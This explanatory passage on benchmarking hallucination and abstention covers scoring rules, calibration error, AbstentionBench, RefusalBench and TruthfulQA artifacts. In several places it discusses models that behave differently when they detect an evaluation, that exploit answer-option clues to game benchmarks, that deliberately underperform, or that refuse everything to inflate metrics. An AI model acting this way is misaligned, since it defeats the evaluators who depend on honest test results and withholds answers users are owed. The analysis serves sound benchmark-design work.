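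Attempt rates also reveal a fixed policy, since they don't change with the penalty. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* compares two models trained to follow a stated accuracy target. One model's abstention rates were almost the same whether the target was 10%, 50% or 90%. The other's average abstention rate rose from about 19% at the 10% target to about 49% at the 90% target. Its accuracy on attempted questions also rose, from about 68% to 81%, but stayed below the 90% target.

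A changing attempt rate isn't enough evidence by itself. A program could read the penalty and refuse questions at random, refusing more of them at higher penalties. Its attempt rate would fall as it should, but its precision would stay the same, because it would discard right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A benchmark report should therefore give both the attempt rate and the precision at each stated penalty.

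### Outside the exam

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, since users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone asking when a medicine expires, for example, doesn't usually say how sure the model must be before answering. An open-rubric score measures how well a model follows a stated threshold, not how well it judges the seriousness of an error. Closed rubrics could test that judgment if each question's penalty suited its context, though Kalai and colleagues note that different kinds of harm are difficult to compare. For now, a benchmark can include both versions and report their scores separately. If a company deploying a model states the threshold in its standing instructions, the open-rubric score is more relevant.

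Models might also learn to follow the rubric only in tests. A sentence offering 75% credit for abstaining is a strong sign of an exam, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar sentences. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) points to evidence that some models may be able to detect when they are being evaluated. The SimpleQA experiment can't show whether models follow the rubric only in tests, because all of its stated rules read like exam rules. A benchmark designer could check by expressing high stakes in everyday language, such as by explaining that the user is having a date carved on a gravestone and would rather leave it off than get it wrong. If a model abstains often when the penalty is 9 points but hardly ever in the gravestone version, its open-rubric score is a poor guide to how it behaves with users.

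### Asking for a probability

Instead of stating a penalty, an evaluator can ask for an answer and the probability that it is right. This only works if the scoring rewards honest reporting of that probability. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If a model states a confidence of q, its score is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Suppose an answer really has a 70% chance of being right:

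- Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- Stating 100% gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.
- Stating 50% gives 0.25, whether the answer is right or wrong.

If the model's stated confidence is q and its true chance of being correct is p, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

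The second term creates a loophole because it is zero when p is 0 as well as when p is 1. A program that answers "banana" to every question about dates and states 0% confidence therefore gets a perfect Brier score. The rule rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly, whether or not its answer is any good.

One fix is to award a point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. The expected total is then p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence. Under this rule, the banana program scores zero.

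This combined score is closely related to the open rubric. Suppose a model gives the same answer at every threshold t and attempts the question exactly when its confidence q is above t. If an abstention earns t, the model's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q + (1 − q²)/2 for a right answer and (1 − q²)/2 for a wrong one. Both averages equal half the combined score plus one half. Asking for a probability once could therefore replace testing at many stated penalties, provided the model acts on the confidence it states.

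A model may not abstain exactly when its stated confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of confidence in four models, the model's verbal rating and a measure based on the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. The verbal ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when a model would abstain even after accounting for the other measure. A test of stated confidence and a test of abstention can therefore give different results for the same model, so someone who needs a model to abstain should test abstention directly.

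### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam uses a different measure of confidence. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, asked models to give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions where it states 50% confidence. To measure calibration error, an evaluator groups answers with similar stated confidence and finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The benchmark reports the root mean square of these gaps, which gives large gaps more weight.

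Most models had calibration errors above 70%. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89%. GPT-5 did better on both measures, answering 25.3% correctly with a calibration error of 50%.

These figures are a useful warning about overconfidence, but Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. First, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence hallucinates in every answer, but its calibration error is a perfect zero because its average confidence and its share of right answers are both 0%. Second, a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the worst possible error, 100%, without ever hallucinating.

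A less extreme way to exploit the measure is for a program to keep GPT-4o's answers but replace every stated confidence with 3%. The calibration error would fall from 89% to about 0.3%, the difference between 3% and GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7%. Someone could choose 3% without knowing which answers were right, just by knowing that the exam was hard.

The choice of questions can make a model's calibration look worse than it is. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that the models used for screening could answer correctly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 right. If the benchmark discards those 80, the model is left with 20 wrong answers at 80% confidence, which is a calibration error of 80%. The real filter was less strict and affects later models less directly, but calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam still shouldn't be taken as an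 estimate of how overconfident a model is on ordinary questions.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns's Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every option in a multiple-choice question, including an added "I don't know" option. With the default settings, the formula is

DCS = (probability of the correct option − total probability of the wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

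The score runs from −1 for complete confidence in wrong options to 1 for complete confidence in the right one. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores zero.

Burns's main example has two models that both give the correct option 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Both would have the same accuracy, because the correct option is the most probable one for each. DCS favours the second model because it puts more of the remaining probability on "I don't know". An evaluator can also weight wrong options more heavily, which raises the confidence a model needs before guessing improves its score, much as a larger L does.

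The score is meant to encourage trustworthy behaviour rather than accurate probabilities. It isn't a proper scoring rule, and Burns doesn't present it as one. It can reward exaggeration. Suppose there are two options besides "I don't know", and a model has good reason to think the first has a 60% chance of being right. If it assigns 60% to the first and 40% to the second, its expected DCS is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it assigns 100% to the first, its expected DCS is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Training a model to maximise DCS would therefore push it towards certainty whenever its confidence was above 50%.

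Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks to DCS and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score, so always choosing "I don't know" would have beaten all six. Burns takes this as a sign that the models tend to hallucinate significantly, but a model can have a negative DCS and still usually pick the right option. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% over three wrong ones has a DCS of −0.2, although its top choice is correct. In its strongest result, the best model had an accuracy of 0.678 and a DCS of 0.19. DCS is useful for comparing how models spread probability across the options, but it needs to appear beside accuracy and can't replace a count of false answers.

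### Can incentives reduce hallucination?

All of these methods assume that a model has some usable information about when it is likely to be wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, learns which words tend to occur together but has no access to the facts the words describe. When a question goes beyond its training data, it produces something that sounds right. On this view, a model has no internal state corresponding to "I don't know" and writes those words only when the context resembles earlier contexts in which they appeared. Rewarding abstention could change how often a model writes them, but couldn't teach it when they are appropriate.

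As evidence, Ackermann and Emanuilov cite their Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, every answer that the program let through was correct. This supports their claim that an outside source of facts can stop false answers, but it doesn't show that nothing else can reduce them. A result with no false answers should also be reported with the share of questions the model attempted.

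The SimpleQA experiment contradicts the stronger part of their argument. All four models had positive net scores when the rule was hidden. Random abstention would move such scores towards zero, because it removes more right answers than wrong ones. When Kalai and colleagues stated the rule for L = 1, all four scores rose instead. The models may have put more effort into their answers once told the rule, but random abstention can't explain the rise.

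The mitigation gives clearer evidence because it worked even without a stated rule. The table below shows how many answers it removed, in percentage points, calculated from the rounded hidden-rule scores.

| Model | Fall in right answers | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 |

Gemini 3 Pro originally gave about five right answers for every two wrong ones, yet the mitigation removed almost two wrong answers for each right one. The check used no database, and only the model that had written the two answers judged whether they agreed. A program outside the model enforced the abstention, as Ackermann and Emanuilov could point out, but the information about which answers to drop came from the model.

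Kumaran and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, looked for this information more directly. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and measured each model's confidence in its choice. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the other factors they tested, such as a question's topic or wording. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so their finding applies to models that were already willing to abstain.

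The researchers also averaged Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to the model's activity while it responded to other questions. This made it abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more. The result suggests that confidence partly determines whether the model abstains. The evidence is limited because they defined confidence as the gap between the model's best answer and its abstain option. The difference they added may therefore partly represent a preference for answering rather than a judgement about being right.

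Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that scoring can't give a model facts it lacks. When the stated penalty was zero, accuracy rose by no more than a point in three of the four unmitigated models. Even with the mitigation, between 9% and 20% of the hidden-rule responses were wrong. Two consistent answers can both be false, and only an outside source would reveal that.

Kalai and colleagues also attribute hallucinations partly to a model's initial training on text. They prove that, under simplified assumptions, a model with only this training will hallucinate on arbitrary facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The two sides agree that this first stage produces false statements, but disagree about whether a model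 can later learn to withhold them. The evidence on that point favours Kalai and colleagues.

The experiment changed the prompts and added a check but didn't retrain any model, so it can't show that new scoring rules would lead developers to build models that hallucinate less. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Three of the Nature article's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, whose models the article tests, and Ackermann and Emanuilov are promoting their own system.

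## Choosing questions so that neither refusing nor guessing wins

A scoring rule can distinguish good judgement from a habit of always refusing or always answering only if the benchmark includes both answerable and unanswerable questions. A program that always refuses gets full marks if every question is unanswerable, while a benchmark with only answerable questions can't show whether a model invents answers to questions that have none.

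### Tests on which refusing is always right

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 100 TruthfulQA questions without any accompanying documents. Because the models were given no evidence, only abstention counted as correct, and every answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one. With no instruction to abstain, all three models scored 0%. When the prompt told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 62%. A program that always prints "ABSTAIN" would also score 100%. Hintsanen says that the test measures whether abstention can be enforced, not how accurate the models are.

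Hintsanen's main experiment has 50 questions, of which only 10 are answerable. The other 40 come with no useful evidence or with sources that contradict each other. A program that always abstains would therefore score 80%, while the three models scored between 50% and 70% without help. Hintsanen also tested an external check that blocks poorly supported answers, which raised the scores to 76% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 80% for GPT-4o-mini and 82% for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o beat the program that always abstains. Yet with the check, all three models answered the 10 answerable questions correctly, and the program would answer none of them. Those 10 questions are too small a share of the total for this difference to show in the overall score.

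A model that always refuses also gets the maximum average score, 3 points, on a test hosted by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues gave 57 models 200 invented names of bacteria. The names range from plain English pairs such as "Blue Apple" to "Pseudobacterium coli", which joins an invented genus to a real species name. The model rates its own knowledge of each bacterium instead of describing it. It gets no points for claiming extensive knowledge, one for intermediate, two for limited and three for refusing or reporting that it has no information. The test does expose models that bluff, since the best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases and the weakest in about 65%.

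One of the three prompts makes this worse because it doesn't offer "no information" as an option. A model that follows the instructions can get at most two points per name on that prompt, while one that ignores them and refuses gets three. The overall ranking averages the three prompts.

The suite's other tests partly make up for this. In a second test, Münch and colleagues ask models to rate their knowledge of thousands of real species and correlate the ratings with the number of Google results for each species. A program that always gave the same reply would show no correlation. LLM-BioEval's *Measuring AI's grasp of microbiology* (2024), the suite's home page, also lists a test in which models predict traits such as whether a species causes disease, and a program that refused would get none of these right. A reader who compared a model's results on all three tests would notice if it only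 refused. However, the ranking on invented names doesn't include the other results, so a model can still rank first there without knowing any microbiology.

### Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions

The remedy is to put answerable and unanswerable questions in the same test. Suppose a benchmark has 100 of each. "Correct behaviour" means giving the right answer to an answerable question or abstaining on an unanswerable one. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

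The table's last row shows an invented model that abstains on 50 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones, and answers 80 of the answerable ones correctly. The final column is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Policy | Correct behaviour | Abstention recall | Abstention F1 | Difference in abstention rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |
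| Always answers, never correctly | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses half at random, answers the rest wrongly | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Imperfect model | 65% | 50% | 0.63 | 40 points |

The program that always refuses ranks first on recall alone. It also ranks first on F1, although the imperfect model is far more useful. F1 also depends on the share u of questions that are unanswerable. Always refusing has a precision of u and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2u/(1 + u), or 0.89 when 80% of the questions are unanswerable. A benchmark's designers should print this always-refuse score next to any F1 they report.

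The difference between the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions is zero for any policy that refuses at the same rate regardless of the question, whatever the mix of the two kinds. A program that refuses 30% of questions at random, for example, refuses about 30% of each kind. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests. Because the difference doesn't measure whether answers are right, a program that abstained on every unanswerable question and answered all the others wrongly would get a perfect 100 points. The difference therefore needs to appear beside the accuracy on answerable questions.

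Equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions are a sensible default because neither always refusing nor always answering can then exceed 50% correct behaviour. Real users probably ask a smaller share of unanswerable questions. If a benchmark reports results for the two kinds separately, readers can reweight them. For a service where 5% of questions are unanswerable, a model that behaves correctly on 80% of answerable questions and 50% of unanswerable ones would score 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%, and always refusing would score 5%.

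### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix questions a model should answer with questions it shouldn't. The unanswerable questions include some with false premises, some whose answers nobody knows, and some that leave out a necessary detail. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

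Seventeen of the datasets already existed. Kirichenko and colleagues made the other three from maths and science benchmarks by keeping each original problem and adding a copy without its background information. Half the questions in these three sets are therefore unanswerable.

In a test of 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on some datasets to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

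Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. These two often invented the missing detail, or expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer. Allowing them longer reasoning generally made their abstention worse.

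This finding rests on two pairs of models from early 2025, so it may not hold for current ones. Longer reasoning also does not always do harm. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and its accuracy at refusing improved by less than one percentage point.

AbstentionBench's main measure is recall, so a model that always refused would beat every other model. Kirichenko and colleagues also calculate precision and F1 but concentrate on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision. That was reasonable for those models, but it won't be once developers train models to do well on the benchmark, because the easiest way to raise recall is to abstain more on everything.

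### RefusalBench

RefusalBench (which calls abstention "refusal") alters questions that come with a source passage. In one example, the question is when the East India Company took control of India, and according to the passage, the company gained a foothold there in 1611. The altered version refers only to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so the model can't tell which company the question is about.

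Muhamed and colleagues used 176 kinds of alteration at three strengths. After a slight alteration, the question is still answerable, so the model should answer it. After a medium or strong alteration, the model should refuse and give the right reason, such as ambiguity or missing information. Language models wrote the alterations, and an item entered the benchmark only if every model that checked it approved. The single-document version has 1,600 items, of which 536 are answerable.

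None of the leading models did well on both the questions they should answer and the questions they should refuse. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%, but only 36.1% on a second version with several documents per question. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single documents, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

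On these figures, GPT-4o's abstention F1 can be at most about 0.85, while always refusing would score 0.80. The difference between its abstention rates on the two kinds of question is less than 36 percentage points, which better shows how poorly it separated them.

Asking the model why a question is unanswerable is a useful defence. On single documents, a program that refused everything and always blamed missing information would give the right reason for only 17% of the unanswerable items. The defence is weaker on the multi-document version, where false premises account for 350 of the 1,056 unanswerable items, so always giving "false premise" as the reason would score 33%, close to Claude 4 Sonnet's 36.1%. Designers who score reasons should also balance how often each reason is correct.

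### Charging over-abstention fairly

Over-abstention means abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly. Abstaining is right when the model would have answered incorrectly, even if the question has an answer. To measure over-abstention, an evaluator therefore first has to find out which questions the model can answer correctly.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, does this with a measure called the False Abstention Cost. Three small models answered 1,000 questions, each with five passages of text. The measure is the share of questions on which a model abstains under another condition, such as a different prompt or a set that includes irrelevant passages, counting only the questions it got right when the passages contained the answer.

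The measure is most useful for comparing different ways of running the same model. The table gives Setiawan's averages over the three models and two sources of questions. The conflict check makes a model abstain if its answer from the passages disagrees with a confident answer from memory.

| Method | Answers given when the passages mislead | False Abstention Cost with good passages | Answers given with good passages |
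|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt doesn't mention abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Prompt invites abstention | 41.6% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Invitation plus conflict check | 13.3% | 49.8% | 33.4% |

The conflict check very rarely answers from misleading passages, but it also abstains on half of the questions that the models had got right. The False Abstention Cost measures this loss, which a score based only on answers from misleading passages would miss.

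The 0.0% in the middle row is misleading, though. Setiawan used the prompt that invites abstention to determine which questions each model could answer, which excluded any question on which the invitation made a model abstain. That prompt therefore scores zero by construction, as Setiawan notes. Compared with the prompt that doesn't mention abstaining, the invitation turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been correct. That is about 173 lost correct answers, or roughly 11% of all the correct answers given without the invitation (arithmetic from rounded figures).

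The same flaw can make an overcautious model look good at deciding when to abstain. Suppose two models could each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly if they tried. Model A answers all 80 in the first pass and abstains on 8 of them in the second, so its False Abstention Cost is 10%. Model B abstains on 60 of its 80 in both passes. It answers the other 20 in the first pass and abstains on only one of them in the second, so its False Abstention Cost is 5%. Model B gets the better score even though it withholds 61 correct answers in the second pass, compared with 8 for model A. If a model refuses everything in the first pass, there are no questions to count and the metric is undefined (0/0).

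An evaluator can fix most of this by requiring an answer to every question in the first pass. Model B's cost would then be 61/80, or 76%, and model A's would stay at 10%. Leaving the invitation to abstain out of the prompt isn't quite enough, because Setiawan's response format always included an "abstain" option and the models sometimes chose it even without the invitation.

When a model is forced to answer, some of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and it would be unfair to penalize it for later abstaining on those questions. A blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. If the evaluator asks the question three times and counts it only if all three answers are right, independent guesses would pass this test about 1.6% of the time.

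Even a forced first pass depends on the model answering as accurately as it can. A model that answers less accurately than it could, or that a developer has trained to do badly when it can't abstain, will have fewer questions in the calculation and fewer chances to lose points. The evaluator should therefore publish the first pass's accuracy and the number of questions it produced. Questions about a supplied passage can also be held to a common standard, whether a person could answer them from the passage, but factual recall has no such standard because different models have learned different facts.

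### Answers that give themselves away

Mixing the questions doesn't help if a model can predict from the wording which response will score. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version is the best-known case. Working with Mark Kurzeja on 256 of the benchmark's questions, Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% without using the question.

One of their rules eliminates any option that implies another option. If "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" both appear as the meaning of a song, neither can be the only correct answer. The other rule picks the odd one out. For a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, one option says that nothing happens, while the others say that you fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself. Always choosing the odd one out gets 73%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 60% for GPT-4 at its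 release. When Turner and Kurzeja had a Gemini model apply both rules without seeing the questions, it got 66.6%. Turner warns that 79.6% may be slightly too high, because Alex Cloud pointed out a logical flaw in the first rule.

TruthfulQA's creators replied in January 2025 with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which introduces a version with one true and one false answer per question. They explain that the original scoring method used the probability a model gave to each answer separately. The odd-one-out trick became possible when other people began showing models all the options together.

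They also argue that models hadn't been using the trick much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the original list. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a guess between two options is right half the time, so scores should rise anyway. The comparison makes it unlikely that models were getting the full benefit of the trick, but they could have been getting some of it. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* warns that future models may exploit the flaw. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, finds that reasoning models are especially good at using answer options.

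The two-option version has its own clues to the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it was right 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably comes from real knowledge, because a model can often recognise a popular myth as false without seeing the question.

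In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier only six features of each answer, including its length, its hedging and its number of negations. Without access to the question or the meaning of the words, the classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was the main clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a word such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly natural in a benchmark about misconceptions, where the true answer is often that the popular belief is wrong.

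Other hallucination benchmarks contain stronger clues than TruthfulQA. In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues measured the clues with the AUC, which here is the chance that the classifier rates a random true answer above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean there were no clues. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and 0.973 for HaluEval QA. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same problem.

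### Hiding, matching and pairing

The first check is to hide the question and see how well a model does from the answer choices alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four models and three multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a program that always picks the most common answer.

For a benchmark with unanswerable questions, the equivalent is to train a simple classifier to predict which items call for abstention from features such as length and punctuation. If the classifier succeeds, a model could learn to use the same features to decide when to abstain. AbstentionBench's three adapted datasets are at risk because the unanswerable copy of each problem is always the shorter one. In Hintsanen's 100-question test, the empty space for documents is an even plainer clue. The evaluator should keep both versions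 of an item in the same set, training or test, so that the classifier can't learn from one version how to treat the other.

After a check finds clues, the designers can rewrite or remove items. Namjoo and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly deletes the pair of answers that most helps the classifier. It kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528. The rankings of 14 models before and after the deletions were similar, with a correlation of 0.915.

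Removing one set of clues can leave others, however. Chandak and colleagues tested GoldenSwag, a subset of the HellaSwag benchmark chosen to be hard to solve from the options alone. A model trained on only the options got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the full HellaSwag. The 476 remaining TruthfulQA pairs are free only of the six clues that Namjoo and colleagues looked for.

It is better to use the same wording for real and invented items from the start. The Helmholtz test already uses identical prompts for every invented name. If it added real species to the same list, a model would have to recognise the names, because the prompts would be the same for both. But "Blue Apple" would still be easy to spot among Latin names, so the invented names should follow the same pattern as the real ones.

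The strictest form of matching is a pair of items that differ only in the detail that makes one of them unanswerable. The model gets credit only if it answers the answerable item correctly and abstains on the other. A model that always refuses or always answers scores zero. A model that refuses at random with probability r gets credit for a pair with probability at most r(1 − r), so it can't expect to score more than 25% even if it knows every answer.

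A third of the slightly altered items in RefusalBench are still answerable, so a model has to work out whether an alteration makes the question unanswerable. If all the altered items were unanswerable, a model could learn to refuse whenever a passage looked altered.

Pairing also shows which kind of unanswerable question models wrongly answer. Setiawan gave models the same question in two versions, one with the answer missing from the passages and one with a false answer planted in a passage. Under the prompt that invites abstention, the three models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. They answered 41.6% when a false answer was planted, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted one. These models would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark that only removed evidence.

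Automatic editing can leave clues, so someone has to read a sample. Setiawan checked 200 of the planted answers and judged 26 broken, including a passage about a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and the Samuel Adams Brewery. When the broken items were removed, the average rate of answering from misleading passages across all methods tested rose from 33.0% to 34.1%, which suggests that the broken ones were slightly easier to catch.

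### Filtering questions by which models failed

Designers often make a benchmark harder by testing questions on existing models and keeping the ones those models get wrong. As with TruthfulQA's filter, this biases the benchmark against the models used for filtering. In an extreme case, two models each know a different, random 70% of the answers, and the designers keep only the questions that the first model got wrong. The first model then scores 0% and the second about 70%, although both know the same number of answers. If the second model is newer, the result looks like a large improvement.

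SimpleQA and version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience used milder filters, which removed a question only if every model in a group got it right. The group was four OpenAI models for SimpleQA and all the leading models for AA-Omniscience. Such a filter removes the same number of correct answers from each model in the group, so it doesn't change their order on accuracy, but it can change how they compare with models outside the group.

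Suppose several leading models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, including the same 40. A model outside the group answers 65 correctly, including 34 of those 40. If the designers drop the 40 shared questions, each leading model has 30 of the remaining 60 right, or 50%. The outside model has 31 right, or 52%, and now ranks above them.

The models used to filter SimpleQA's questions all came from OpenAI, which published the benchmark, so any disadvantage falls mainly on its own models. Claude's low scores on SimpleQA don show how much the filter lowered the scores of OpenAI's models, because nobody outside the company can test those models on the discarded questions. AA-Omniscience's filter should have less effect on comparisons between leading developers, but it may favor weaker models and those released later.

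These filters lower accuracy and net scores, but they don't change the conditional hallucination rate of the models used for filtering, because that rate excludes correct answers.

RefusalBench's single-document version starts from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. If one of those models fails on an altered version, the alteration is the likely cause. Muhamed and colleagues also tested much smaller models, which hadn't passed this screening. When one of them fails, it may not have been able to answer the original question either.

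A filter can favour certain questions even if it doesn't use any model's score. Setiawan could plant a convincing false answer for only 532 of the 1,000 questions, and these were easier than the rest. On one of the two sources, models given good passages were 22.6 points more accurate on them than on the other questions. Setiawan therefore compared missing and misleading evidence only on the 532 questions that had both versions.

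Designers who need hard questions can reduce the bias from filtering by using models from several developers, and they should name the exact versions. They should also keep a random sample of questions from before the filtering and report every model's score on it. If a model used for filtering ranks much lower on the filtered questions than on the random sample, designers should suspect the filter first.

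## Scoring long answers and summaries, where saying little can pass for accuracy

Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions exposes a model that refuses too often. But a model writing a biography or summarising a report can avoid mistakes without refusing. It can make a few safe claims and stop, write sentences too vague to be false, or copy from the source. Its attempt rate is then 100%, the same as for a model that writes a full, informative answer.

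### Checking a text claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so evaluators split it into short claims and check each one. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two claims. *FActScore*, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced a benchmark called LongFact and an automatic checker called SAFE. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and checks them one at a time. For each claim, it writes a Google query, reads the snippets that come back, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

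The precision of a long text is the share of its claims that are true. Like precision on short questions, it doesn't measure how much the model left out. A model that makes only two claims about Curie, both true, has a precision of 100%. One that makes 40 claims, 36 of them true, tells the reader far more but has a precision of only 90%.

### A target number of claims

Measuring what a text leaves out requires a list of everything it should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that such a list is usually impossible to write. The LongFact paper therefore uses a target number of claims, K. Recall@K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and Recall@K.

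With K = 40, the two-claim answer has a recall of 2/40, or 0.05. Its F1@K is 2 × 1 × 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.10. The longer answer's precision and recall are both 0.90, so its F1@K is also 0.90.

The table shows these two answers and four others, at two values of K.

| Answer | Precision | F1@K, K = 20 | F1@K, K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 claims, both true | 100% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 20 claims, all true | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
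| 40 claims, 36 true | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 useful claims and 38 truisms | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 claims, all false | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 0 |

F1@K solves the problem of very short answers, but it gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as 40 false claims, as the last two rows show. This is because the definition in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the score to zero when a text has no supported claims.

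F1@K also rewards guessing. If S of a text's n claims are supported, and S is at most K, then F1@K = 2S/(K + n). This is SimpleQA's F-score with K in place of the number of questions, so the same result holds. Until the text reaches K supported claims, adding another raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. With K = 40 and two claims that are certain to be supported, a third raises the expected score if its chance is above about 5%.

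If the model adds 38 guesses, each with a 20% chance of being true, to its two certain claims, its expected score rises from 0.10 to 0.24, although about 30 of its 40 claims are now false. Once a text has K supported claims, recall can't rise, so another claim improves the expected score only if its chance of being true is higher than the share of true claims in the text so far.

Padding an answer with truisms is even safer. A biography saying that Curie had parents, lived on Earth and was once a child makes three true claims. An extractor might skip some of these, but F1@K gives each one it extracts the same weight as the claim that she won a Nobel Prize.

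### Choosing K

Like the error penalty L for short answers, K can decide which model wins. In the table, the answer with 20 true claims beats the one with 36 out of 40 when K is 20 but loses when K is 40. The order changes between K = 22 and K = 23.

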